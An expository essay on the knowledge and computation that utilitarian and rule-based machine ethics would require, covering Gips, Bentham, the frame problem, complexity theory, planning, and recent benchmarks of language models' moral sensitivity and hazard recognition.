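# What it would cost a machine to calculate the right action: knowledge, prediction and computation in utilitarian and rule-based ethics

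## What a utilitarian calculation asks of a machine

Machine ethics is the study of how computers and robots could make moral decisions, and whether they could make them well. Researchers have mostly started from two families of moral theory. Act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the available one that produces the most total wellbeing. Deontological theories hold that duties or rules require or forbid some actions, whatever their results. For example, a utilitarian deciding whether to break a promise considers the consequences, while a deontologist may hold that the promise must be kept simply because it was made.

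In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, an early paper on the subject, the computer scientist Gips (1991) doubted that theories which judge actions by their consequences are the best suited to a robot, though he granted that they might seem so at first, and might also seem the most "scientific". Utilitarianism can look easier to program than rule-based ethics because it ends in a number, but Gips's doubts concerned what a machine would need before it had any numbers to add.

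### From Bentham's list to a weighted sum

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form, made the best-known early proposal for a moral calculation in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He listed seven dimensions of a pleasure or pain:

- intensity, or how strong it is
- duration
- certainty or uncertainty, or how likely it is to come about
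- propinquity or remoteness, or how soon it will come
- fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- purity, the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- extent, the number of people it reaches

For each person an act affects, Bentham's procedure adds up the pleasures it brings them, including later ones, and subtracts the pains. It then adds everyone's balances together. Bentham supplied no unit for intensity, and he did not expect anyone to go through all this before every judgement. Utilitarians still say that nobody needs to calculate each time. Similarly, the philosopher Colin Allen suggests in *The Future of Moral Machines* that moral theories may serve mainly to assess actions afterwards.

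Two centuries after Bentham, Gips wrote down what a robot would need in order to reason in this way:

1. a description of how things stand around it
2. a procedure for listing the actions open to it
3. a forecast, for each of those actions, of the situation it would lead to
4. a measure of how good or desirable each of those situations would be

He regarded only the evaluation as the ethical part of the system. He gave it a general form, the weighted sum Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the amount of pleasure, happiness or goodness that person i has in the resulting situation and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. The robot calculates this sum for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

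Different weights give different moralities. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which Gips remarks makes the calculations easier. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight, while a utilitarian weights everybody equally. Someone who worries that a large total can hide a few wretched lives may give extra weight to the badly off, and Gips suspected that most people in practice give extra weight to those they know. The formula doesn't specify these weights or which beings to include in the sum. Philosophers call a being whose wellbeing or rights count in deciding what to do a moral patient. Gips asked whether fetuses, whales and robots are moral patients, and a programmer would have to settle the answer before the machine could calculate the sum.

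Gips saw no difficulty in the arithmetic. For a million people, it takes a million multiplications and about as many additions, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second. He saw two difficulties in getting the numbers to add. The first was the "extreme difficulty" of programming a machine to predict what an action will do. The second was "a tremendous problem of measurement", which is how to predict pleasure or wellbeing in individuals so that one person's amount can be added to another's, or even compared with it.

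### A patient refuses her medicine

A robot looks after an elderly woman at home. She refuses her evening tablet when it is due. The robot can remind her, wait an hour, phone her daughter or alert a nurse.

Gips's third requirement speaks of *the* situation that would result from an action. The robot does not have that. If it reminds her, she may take the tablet or she may not. *Deontology for Consequentialists*, an essay on how the two families of theory differ, puts the consequence for practice plainly: because nobody can predict the effects of actions perfectly, the closest anyone can come to acting on actual results is to act on expected utility. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Joined to Gips's sum, it gives this for an action a:

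EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(o)

The inner sum adds up everyone's wellbeing in one outcome o. The outer sum multiplies each outcome's total by the probability of that outcome if the robot does a, then adds the results. The table applies the formula to the four options, with only two outcomes for each. All its figures are invented for illustration.

| Action | Chance she takes the tablet | Total wellbeing if she does | Total wellbeing if she does not | Expected utility |
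| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remind her | 0.5 | +8 | −4 | 2.0 |
| Wait an hour | 0.7 | +7 | −6 | 3.1 |
| Phone her daughter | 0.8 | +4 | −7 | 1.8 |
| Alert a nurse | 0.9 | +3 | −8 | 1.9 |

Each total is itself a weighted sum. The +4 for a successful phone call might consist of +6 for the patient, −2 for the daughter, who has to leave a meeting, and 0 for the nurse, each with a weight of 1.

On these figures the robot should wait. If the chance of success after an hour were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the expected utility of waiting would drop to 1.8, and reminding her now would be best. Calculating the last column took eight multiplications and four additions. But whether the robot does the right thing depends on a probability that nobody has measured, and the woman's mood may have changed since yesterday.

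A robot may not need to do any of this if its designers can do the thinking beforehand. The magazine *Yale Scientific* gives the example of a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medication, and says that if the robot has little autonomy, its designers can foresee the situations it will meet and program a response to each. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about a book he wrote with the ethicist Wendell Wallach, Allen says they call this operational morality. They use the term functional morality for machines in more open surroundings, which must detect the morally relevant features of a situation and choose for themselves. Allen says the distinction is not sharp. A care robot in a private home could fall on either side of it, and the demands of calculation matter to the extent that the robot meets situations nobody planned for.

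### What either kind of theory needs to know

A robot that followed rules would not need the table, but early writers on machine ethics thought it would still need the knowledge behind it. In a lecture on the computational side of both families of theory, Wallach (2007) named three things that a machine needs whichever family its designers choose: knowledge of human behaviour and psychology, knowledge of the effects of its actions in the world, and an ability to estimate whether its initial information is sufficient. He treated all three as parts of the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of keeping a decision manageable when almost anything might be relevant.

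The same applies even to very short lists of rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics tell a robot not to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, to obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and to protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, points out that a robot would need an extensive knowledge base to apply these laws properly, including knowledge of exceptions and of human motivations. The care robot cannot apply the first law without some estimate of how one missed tablet would affect the person it looks after, or the second without being able to tell whether her refusal is considered or confused. A deontologist may say that results do not decide what is right, but a robot still has to find out about results to follow a rule that mentions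 harm.

Wallach's article also lists the tasks designers face when they build a moral theory into a machine from the top down, stating the theory first and having the machine apply it. They have to frame the problem, weigh values against each other, resolve conflicts between rules, calculate consequences, make sure that information is adequate, allow for human motives, and stop the program from looping endlessly. Calculating consequences is mainly a problem for utilitarian theories and resolving conflicts between rules is mainly one for deontological theories, but both kinds need adequate information and have to allow for human motives.

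This line of work goes back to a 2000 paper by Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. Allen recalls that he began it by asking the technical question of whether theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. *Consciousness and Ethics* (Wallach, Allen and Franklin, 2011) credits Gips and the 2000 paper with introducing both the top-down approach and the bottom-up approach, in which a machine learns from reward and experience. Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit then examined the limits of each, in work including a joint 2008 paper, and proposed that sophisticated moral machines may need a hybrid. They added that reasoning about moral information would not be enough. Depending on the setting, a machine may also need emotions, empathy, sociability, a body, a grasp of what its symbols mean, consciousness, and a theory of mind, which is the capacity to work out what others believe and want.

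The same authors say that a machine confined to a narrow domain may need few or none of these capacities. Wallach thought financial systems could calculate net welfare without any emotional intelligence, while a service robot in health care or the home would have to read the emotional states of the people around it.

These early statements came from thinking through cases, and they left open how much knowledge of psychology or of causes would be enough. Some of the supporting remarks were also about the software of the time. Wallach, for example, said in a December 2006 lecture that computers cope badly with incomplete information, a claim that can become outdated as software improves. The list of things a machine would need to know has lasted better because it follows from the content of the theories. Nobody can apply "maximize wellbeing" or "do no harm" to an action without knowing anything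 about its effects on people.

### Counting the steps

Even if the robot has all the knowledge it needs, it still has to compute the right action. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that measures how much work a problem takes. Theorists count the elementary steps a method needs and study how that number grows with the size of the input. They count steps rather than seconds because seconds depend on the machine. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, explains the idea with a salad bar, following an earlier textbook example.

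Suppose a customer wants the best-tasting salad from n ingredients. She could rate each ingredient separately and take every one she likes, which requires only n ratings. But the taste of one ingredient can depend on the others. She may love pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes but find them disgusting together. To be sure of finding the best salad, she has to consider all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. With thirty ingredients, there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and considering one per second would take about 34 years.

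The first method takes polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n, n² or n³. Computer scientists generally treat a problem as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. The second method takes exponential time, because each extra ingredient doubles the work. When n is 60, n² is 3,600 and 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion. Faster hardware helps less than one would think, since doubling the speed allows only one more ingredient in the same time. A taster who could judge a billion salads a second would finish 50 ingredients in 13 days and 60 in about 37 years. (The paper gives the last figure as 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

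Moral choices can have the same structure, because actions combine much as ingredients do. Phoning the daughter and alerting the nurse may each do good separately, but doing both within five minutes may frighten the patient and annoy everyone.

Three terms describe problems beyond the tractable ones.

A problem is **NP-hard** if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. One problem in NP is whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly 1,000. Finding the right selection may take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed selection by adding it up. No fast general method is known for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists, though nobody has proved it. Stenseke classifies finding the optimal salad as NP-hard.

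**PSPACE-complete** problems are among the hardest that a machine can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input and no set limit on time. Theorists believe that they are harder than the problems in NP. They often have the form of a game. For example, can the robot say something, and then choose an action based on her answer, so that she ends up taking the tablet whatever she says and does? A proposed answer has to cover every reply she might make, so it is no longer a short list to check.

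A problem is **undecidable** if no algorithm can give the correct answer for every input, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, is undecidable. If a perfect checker existed, one could write a program that takes another program's text and uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when run on its own text. The new program would then do the opposite, running forever if the checker's result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When the new program is run on its own text, the checker's result is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

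An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, but there is no upper limit on its difficulty. For example, the halting problem is NP-hard, as Stenseke notes, and it is also undecidable.

These results all describe the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no known method is fast on *every* input, but a particular input may still be easy. The care robot, with four options and two outcomes, finished after a dozen operations. Even the halting problem has easy instances, such as a program that prints one line and ends. Stenseke mentions that theorists also study best and average cases, and that a helpful arrangement of the ingredients in a salad bar might spare the customer most of the search. The label "tractable" can also mislead, because a method that takes n⁵⁰ steps is polynomial but useless. A hardness result therefore matters for a real robot only if the robot will meet the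 hard inputs, and a proof of hardness doesn't usually establish whether it will.

### Missing facts, too many steps, no algorithm

A machine trying to find the right action can fail because it lacks a fact. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* isolates this failure by imagining a robot whose whole ethics is a single simple rule, which makes a perfect ethical reasoner trivial to build. If the robot still does wrong, the fault must lie in how it forms the reasoner's inputs. For example, a care robot with the rule "alert the nurse if the patient misses her tablet" will wrongly alert the nurse if the patient swallowed the tablet while the robot's camera was pointing at the door. More computing power would not prevent this error, but a better sensor or a question to the patient might.

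Allen says in his interview that even with perfect information, there is not enough time in the world to compute all the consequences of an action. Computer scientists similarly separate having information from computing with it by imagining an oracle, a device that answers one kind of question in a single step. If a machine had an oracle for the facts, it would still have to do the remaining computation. Allen offers no proof, and the amount of computation depends on how many actions and outcomes the machine has to consider and whether they can be combined. A faster machine helps a little, and settling for a good action instead of the best one may help a great deal.

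More facts or more time cannot make an undecidable problem solvable. In Turing's argument, the checker already has the full text of the program and unlimited time to run. Narrowing the question can still help. No program can tell, for every possible piece of software, whether that software will one day stop sending reminders, but a care robot only needs an answer for the pill dispenser in the kitchen, and an engineer may well be able to write a program that provides it.

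## Describing the situation: how much of the world must be known

To compare actions, a machine first needs a description of its situation. A robot starts with data such as camera images, sound or the log of a pill dispenser, and a program without a body may start with a passage of text. The machine has to turn this data into statements such as "she has refused the tablet" or "nobody else is in the house" before it can add up wellbeing or apply a rule about harm.

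For the care robot whose elderly patient will not take her evening tablet, the description has to settle at least four questions:

- Did she refuse? "No" may be her answer to the robot or a remark to the television, and silence may mean that she did not hear.
- Is she a competent adult? She may understand what the tablet is for and have decided against it, or an infection may have left her confused since the morning.
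- Is there a dangerous dose? Missing a vitamin matters little. Missing a heart drug may matter a great deal, and taking it twice may be worse than missing it.
- Who else does this affect? A grandchild staying the night could find a tablet left on the table.

One missing fact can change which action is right. Suppose the daughter visited at four o'clock and gave her mother the tablet early, and the dispenser has no record of it. If the robot persuades the mother to take another, she gets a double dose. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a double dose is worth −10 and no further tablet is worth 0. With the probabilities used earlier, reminding her has an expected utility of −5 instead of 2, and waiting an hour has −7 instead of 3.1. The robot should leave her alone, and the more persuasive it is, the more harm it does by trying. Rules are just as vulnerable to missing facts. For example,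 "Respect a competent adult's refusal" gives the wrong result if the robot has not noticed that she is delirious.

A fuller description of a situation takes the robot more work, though a designer might want it to describe everything to be safe. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a simple measure of that work. It represents a situation as a graph, with a node for each morally relevant entity and an arrow wherever one directly affects another, and counts the nodes and arrows together. Four people who all affect each other make 4 nodes and 12 arrows, or 16 items in total. A hundred such people make 10,000. The robot can save effort by treating "the family" as a single node, but it must then treat everyone in the family alike. The measure also assumes that somebody has already picked out the morally relevant entities, which is the harder task.

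### What an action leaves unchanged

Artificial intelligence researchers first met this difficulty in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which arises when someone tries to write down in logic what actions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two statements: painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a certain place puts it there. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone can tell that it is still blue, but the two statements imply only that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving it changed its colour.

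The obvious fix is to add statements that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. Logicians call these frame axioms. Because most actions change few properties, a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of them. A care robot with 50 actions and 1,000 properties to track (illustrative figures) would need nearly 50,000, most of them as trivial as "phoning the daughter does not change the patient's date of birth".

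Researchers wanted to replace all this with one default: assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The default has to give way to exceptions, such as someone moving the object into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express this, because adding a statement never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel old conclusions. Early attempts gave odd results even for simple stories, and a full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects and indirect effects. The encyclopedia nevertheless describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". Engineers who build robots without logical representations do not encounter it in their daily work.

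### Finding what matters without checking everything

Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how an agent can find the facts that bear on what it is doing without going through every fact it has. Daniel Dennett illustrated this in a 1984 essay, *Cognitive Wheels*, with three successive robot designs, which Gordon Briggs summarises in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. R1 fails because it misses a basic implication of its own action. R1D1 draws out implications, but fails because it spends its time on ones that are irrelevant to the task. R2D1 sets the irrelevant ones aside, but fails because it spends its time identifying and logging them.

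A care robot moving a tea tray could fail in all these ways. It might carry the tray to the kitchen without inferring that the pill on it will go too. If it draws more inferences, the pill might be due while it is still working out whether moving the tray changes the colour of the curtains. And if it has to label the curtains irrelevant before ignoring them, the labelling itself takes time.

Programmers have a partial remedy, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates only the facts that an action is meant to change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's location. It doesn't check whether there was a spoon in the cup, because its goal has nothing to do with spoons. This keeps the computation manageable, and losing track of a spoon is harmless. The same omission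 could matter if the cup held tomorrow's tablets, because the robot would then have the wrong location recorded for them.

Which facts are relevant also depends on the robot's purpose. When it takes a cup out of the cupboard, the relevant result is that it can fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is clear if it is cleaning. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programming rules for which facts matter in each context leads to a regress. He said the robot has to recognise the context from its relevant features, but needs a wider context to know which features those are. Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant, so no boundary drawn in advance is safe. McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences, even when they have all the information they need. Fodor answered that this does not explain where people draw the boundary or how a machine should.

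The dispute remains open, and Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to the logical problem. McDermott's reply is quite persuasive for the designer of a care robot, because the robot only needs to notice about as much as a good nurse would. But that is a lower standard than act utilitarianism sets, because an act utilitarian holds that the right action depends on all its consequences, including those that follow from a fact the nurse overlooked.

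Moral relevance raises the same problem. The colour of a tablet usually has no moral importance, but it matters if the pharmacy changes supplier and a patient refuses the new tablets because she thinks they are someone else's. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), argue that the frame problem favours the view that exceptionless general principles cannot capture all of morality. Their argument starts from the trouble that relevance has caused for theories of the mind as a rule-following program. If people can find what is relevant without a complete set of rules, they may be able to master morality without one too.

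The argument favours this conclusion but does not prove it. Someone could accept that people learn by practice to spot the relevant facts, and still hold that a few principles explain *why* those facts are relevant. The argument is stronger against giving the robot a fixed checklist of morally relevant features, which would probably omit the colour of the tablet.

### A perfect reasoner with bad inputs

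Briggs describes a case in which a perfect ethical reasoner fails because its inputs are bad. His imaginary robot has one rule, never to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. It also has a correct record of who owns each tower, and the red one belongs to someone else. If the operator orders it to knock down the red tower, it refuses. If he orders it to stand in front of the red tower and then go straight, it drives through the cans, because nobody programmed it to infer that driving forward would knock them down. A programmer can add that inference, but will then need others for a tower hidden behind another one and for a tower that topples onto its neighbour.

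The operator then lies, saying that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. The robot accepts this and drives on. Briggs next imagines a version that trusts its own sensors over the operator's word. It rejects that lie but complies when the operator claims that the owner has let him have the tower. A later version stops accepting anything from an operator who has given a forbidden order. This stops the liar from fooling it, but also prevents an honest user who has mixed up two towers from explaining the mistake. To tell these users apart, the robot would have to infer what they know and intend.

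Briggs's examples are thought experiments, but they support his argument because each wrong act follows from something false or missing in the description, such as "the tower is green". A care robot that respects competent refusals could be misled in the same way by a relative who falsely said the patient had dementia. Briggs sees nothing that makes the problem unsolvable in principle, though in the early 2010s he thought a solution might be far off.

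### Everyday knowledge from language models

Much of what these robots lack is common knowledge, such as the fact that a tower of cans falls over when something drives into it. Programmers used to have to enter such facts by hand. The best-known attempt, the Cyc project, set out in the 1980s to write down common sense in logical form. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls Cyc's results "rather unimpressive" given the huge resources that went into it.

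Large language models pick up a great deal of this knowledge by learning to predict text. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tests one part of it in English and Japanese. (In linguistics, a "frame" is the background knowledge that a word brings to mind. It is unrelated to the frame problem.) The multiple-choice questions check whether a model can distinguish the kinds of situation that one verb evokes in different contexts, as "run" does in "run a bath" and "run a shop". Several large models scored above the human reference, while small models struggled.

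A designer with access to such a model would no longer have to enter the fact about falling cans, but the system would still have to use that fact at the right moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but that the puzzle is how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task.

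Language models also share some of the weakness of Briggs's gullible robot. The benchmark *FramingQA* (2026) covers law, medicine, finance and robotics, and its questions present the same fact with different assumptions built into the wording. Models gave inconsistent answers about the fact even though they had the same evidence each time.

### Whether models notice what nobody points out

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that models detect moral content broadly, but calls detection "a low bar". A care robot also has to pick out the facts that matter. Most tests of moral reasoning don't require this, because the people who wrote the test cases have already done it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports that these writers include only details with obvious moral importance, use verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and end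 with a question that clearly calls for a moral judgement.

Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with members of the public, first on twelve published cases of this kind. They showed pairs of answers to 590 assessors, who judged which answer had better identified the morally important features. Four models did better than the public and the other two did about as well. The researchers then used twelve unpublished stories that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, and removed the morally loaded language. No model did better than the public on these stories, and three did worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model.

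The differences are moderate, though the researchers call this a "striking reversal". Converted from log-odds to percentages, the scores imply that assessors would prefer GPT-4o, the best model on the published cases, to the human answer about 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 41% of the time on the new stories. The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each case. For the new stories, they included answers from professional philosophers, who did no better than the public. Philosophers may have no special skill at this, or lay assessors comparing pairs of answers may be unable to detect it.

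A year later, much of the same group tested newer models and came to a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 short moral cases and made noisy versions by adding an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an earlier chat about something else. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of the clean and noisy versions, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were in meaning. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed similar. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for answers about unrelated cases.

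The result shows that the lists are stable, but a stable list can still be wrong. The researchers point out that a model producing the same generic content for every case would look perfectly stable. Averaging can also hide a single omission. Suppose nine of ten features match at 0.88, and the tenth, which is missing from the noisy list, has no match closer than 0.60. The average is still 0.85, even though the missing feature could be the tablet that the daughter gave at four o'clock. The researchers had also asked the models to look for morally relevant features, an advantage that a robot at work usually lacks.

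*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents with booking tools, using requests that never mentioned animal welfare. For a customer who wants an authentic Seville spectacle, for example, the agent finds seven options, including a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls. The researchers ran thirteen such scenarios and varied the prices, ratings and order of the options. An agent choosing at random would have avoided the options they classed as animal exploitation 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 only 19%.

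An agent that simply tried to give customers what they asked for would score badly on this test, because the researchers designed each request so that a harmful option matched it best. The low scores therefore don't prove that the models failed to notice the animals. In a second condition, the agent's instructions described a travel company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" they touch. The rate of avoiding harmful options rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average of 48. Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the models could reason about animal welfare but did not do so by default, though they grant that some of the gain may come from a general ability to follow instructions. The test cannot distinguish an agent that never takes the bull into account from one that does but gives it no weight. In either case, most of the models had enough knowledge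 to choose differently once a statement of company values made the animals relevant.

These tests all supplied the situation as text. A care robot has to start from what its cameras show, and even a small perception error in a home can lead to serious injury, according to *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026). In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens and asked eleven models to identify them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, though the researchers tested it on only 100 examples because of the cost. It identified 52.5% of the hazards from images alone and 92.5% when also given an accurate text description of the objects in view. Most of its misses therefore came from misreading the images rather than from not knowing what is dangerous.

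Models that recognised a hazard did not always deal with it. When the models had to plan a household task and remove any hazard before continuing, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 33.1% of cases from images and 60.1% with the text description. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), which tests models on robot manipulation tasks, also found failures after a model had correctly recognised the hazard. In one *SafetyALFRED* scene, a robot has to wash a butter knife in a sink where someone has left a phone. Even if the model sees the phone and knows that water will ruin it, it must also plan to remove the phone before turning on the tap.

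## Listing actions and combining them into plans

Suppose the care robot now has a complete and accurate description of the home. It still has to find the best course of action. Stenseke isolates one part of that work by giving the machine an oracle that returns the total value of any course of action. With this oracle, the robot doesn't have to predict anything or measure anyone's wellbeing. It only has to choose which courses of action to check and remember the one with the highest value.

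### From four questions to billions of billions

If the robot can take only one action, it must query the oracle about each of its n options and pick the best, because any option it skipped might be the best. Stenseke writes out this procedure and counts 3 + 5n machine operations, or 23 for the robot's four options (reminding the patient, waiting, phoning her daughter and alerting a nurse). If the oracle gives separate figures for pleasure, fairness and trust, and the robot adds them up, it needs three queries per action instead of one.

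The robot might also combine two actions. There are n(n + 1)/2 ways to choose one or two actions from n, so four actions give ten choices. The order can matter too. If the robot phones the daughter first, she may change her mother's mind before anyone calls a nurse. If each pair is counted in both orders, the total is n², so a hundred actions give 10,000 choices, which is still very little work for a computer.

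The number of possible plans grows rapidly when the robot can combine any number of actions. With n actions available, there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets of one or more actions. If order matters and no action occurs twice, four actions give 4 sequences of one action, 12 of two, 24 of three and 24 of four, or 64 in all. For n actions, the total is e × n!, rounded down, minus 1, where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n.

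| Actions available | One action | One or two, in any order | Any set | Any sequence without repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion questions a second, the robot could go through all the sets that can be formed from twenty actions in about a millisecond. Going through the sequences would take about 210 years, and adding a twenty-first action would raise that to about 4,400 years.

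These counts leave out repeated actions and the option of doing nothing, which adds one more choice. A robot that can repeat actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to fill ten steps from four actions, and if there is no limit on the number of steps, there are infinitely many plans. Stenseke also points out that his cases assume the situation stays the same while the machine is computing.

### When the robot can skip most of the questions

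The robot has to ask about every set of actions only if a set can have any value, whatever the other sets are worth. Suppose it has asked about all but one of the sets that can be made from twenty actions. The last set could be worthless or better than all the others, and the 1,048,574 answers the robot already has don't help it find out which. A faster processor wouldn't help either, because the robot is missing an answer. It can't even be sure that its best set so far is nearly the best, since the last one might be worth a thousand times as much.

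Real values usually have some structure. In the simplest case, the value of doing several actions is the sum of what each is worth alone. Twenty questions are then enough for twenty actions, and the robot does every action with a positive value.

The robot also has less to compute when the actions fall into groups that don't affect each other. Suppose the twenty actions are split evenly among medicine, meals, heating, visitors and the garden. Each group of four has 15 possible sets, so the robot can find the best overall combination with 75 questions instead of 1,048,575. If order matters only within a group, it needs 5 × 64 = 320 questions, which take a third of a microsecond instead of 210 years.

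Weaker kinds of structure can still help. An action often adds less value when the robot has already done more. For example, a phone call from the daughter may achieve little if a reminder has already half persuaded the patient. Computer scientists call a value function with these diminishing returns submodular. *Universal set families for maximization of nonnegative submodular and XOS functions* (Chekuri, Ueltzen and Vondrák, 2026) summarises what is possible when a machine can ask an oracle for the value of any set.

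Suppose the robot has time for five of its twenty actions, and an extra action never makes things worse. It can pick the best single action, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. This takes 90 questions, whereas checking every set of five would take 15,504. The result is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible, and Chekuri and colleagues note that this guarantee is the best available. *Submodular Maximization in Exactly n Queries* (2024) gives a method that needs only 20 questions, one for each action, and guarantees a quarter of the best possible. If extra actions can make things worse and the robot can take any number of them, the best guarantee for a practical number of questions is half.

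Two assumptions make these guarantees less useful in ethics than they look. One is that no set has a negative value, but a robot can do more harm than good. Suppose the worst set is worth −100 and the best is worth +10. Adding 100 to every value removes the negatives, but half of the new maximum of 110 is 55, which is −45 on the original scale.

The other assumption, that returns diminish, fails when actions are worth much more together than apart. Calling an ambulance and unlocking the front door for the crew each do little good without the other. Assuming some other kind of structure doesn't always help. *Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design for Non-Monotone Submodular Objectives* (2019) covers values that are the highest of several additive scores. Even for these, a machine may need exponentially many questions to guarantee anything useful, because two such value functions can agree on almost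 every set of actions it asks about.

### Knowing every value and still having to search

So far we have measured difficulty by the number of questions a machine has to ask. NP-hardness concerns the computing it has to do once it has its input. A machine can need to ask only a few questions and still face an NP-hard problem.

In a hypothetical care home with sixty residents, some residents quarrel with each other. The robot can move any of them to a second dining room, and each quarrelling pair it separates adds one to the total. It first asks the oracle about moving each resident alone, which shows how many people that resident quarrels with. It then asks about moving each pair of residents together. If the two quarrel with each other, moving both separates two fewer pairs than the sum of their individual figures, so the answers also show who quarrels with whom.

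After 1,830 questions, the robot can work out the value of any seating plan without the oracle, but it still has to find the best one. This is an NP-hard problem called Max Cut. Checking every group the robot could move would take about 37 years at a billion groups a second, though better methods may be quick for many care homes.

The two kinds of result also differ in how certain they are. The argument about the one missing set is a complete proof, but NP-hardness rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP, which computer scientists conjecture but haven't proved. If someone disproved it, the robot could seat the residents quickly, but it would still need 2ⁿ − 1 questions when values can be anything at all. Writing those values in a table wouldn't help, because the table would have 2ⁿ − 1 entries. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2014) uses an oracle because such a table could be very large, and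 measures a method's speed by counting questions.

### Planning from a short description

Planning programs work from a short description of what each action requires and what it changes, without an oracle or a table of every possible plan. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses STRIPS, one of the earliest languages for such descriptions, which came from the Stanford Research Institute. A STRIPS problem lists conditions that can be true or false, the actions, the starting state and the goal. The action "hand the patient the cup" might require that the robot is holding the cup and that the patient is awake. Afterwards, the patient is holding the cup and the robot isn't.

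Thirty true-or-false conditions can describe 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, different states, and the planner has to find a path through them from the start to the goal. In *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) write that a major reason planning is hard is that the map of states is exponentially larger than the description the planner receives.

The path can also be extremely long. With n conditions, the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because a longer one would return to an earlier state and the planner could cut out the loop. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With thirty discs, even the shortest solution takes 1,073,741,823 moves.

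Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. One half of the proof shows that a moderate amount of memory is enough. To find out whether a billion steps can lead from one state to another, a program tries every state as a halfway point and checks whether half a billion steps are enough to reach it and half a billion more to finish. It checks each half the same way, and after about thirty halvings it is down to single steps. It therefore has to store only about thirty halfway points at once, though it may run for a very long time.

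The other half shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander represents the memory contents of a computer with limited memory as conditions, and the steps of its program as actions. A plan exists exactly when the program ends by accepting its input. A planner that was fast on every planning problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but, as Bylander notes, nobody has proved it.

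Simpler actions don't necessarily make planning easy. The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. If each action has only one precondition and one effect, the problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows whether it is also PSPACE-complete, according to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*. They found that with six conditions, the longest plan that any such problem requires has 39 actions. The computation took about two weeks on one processor core.

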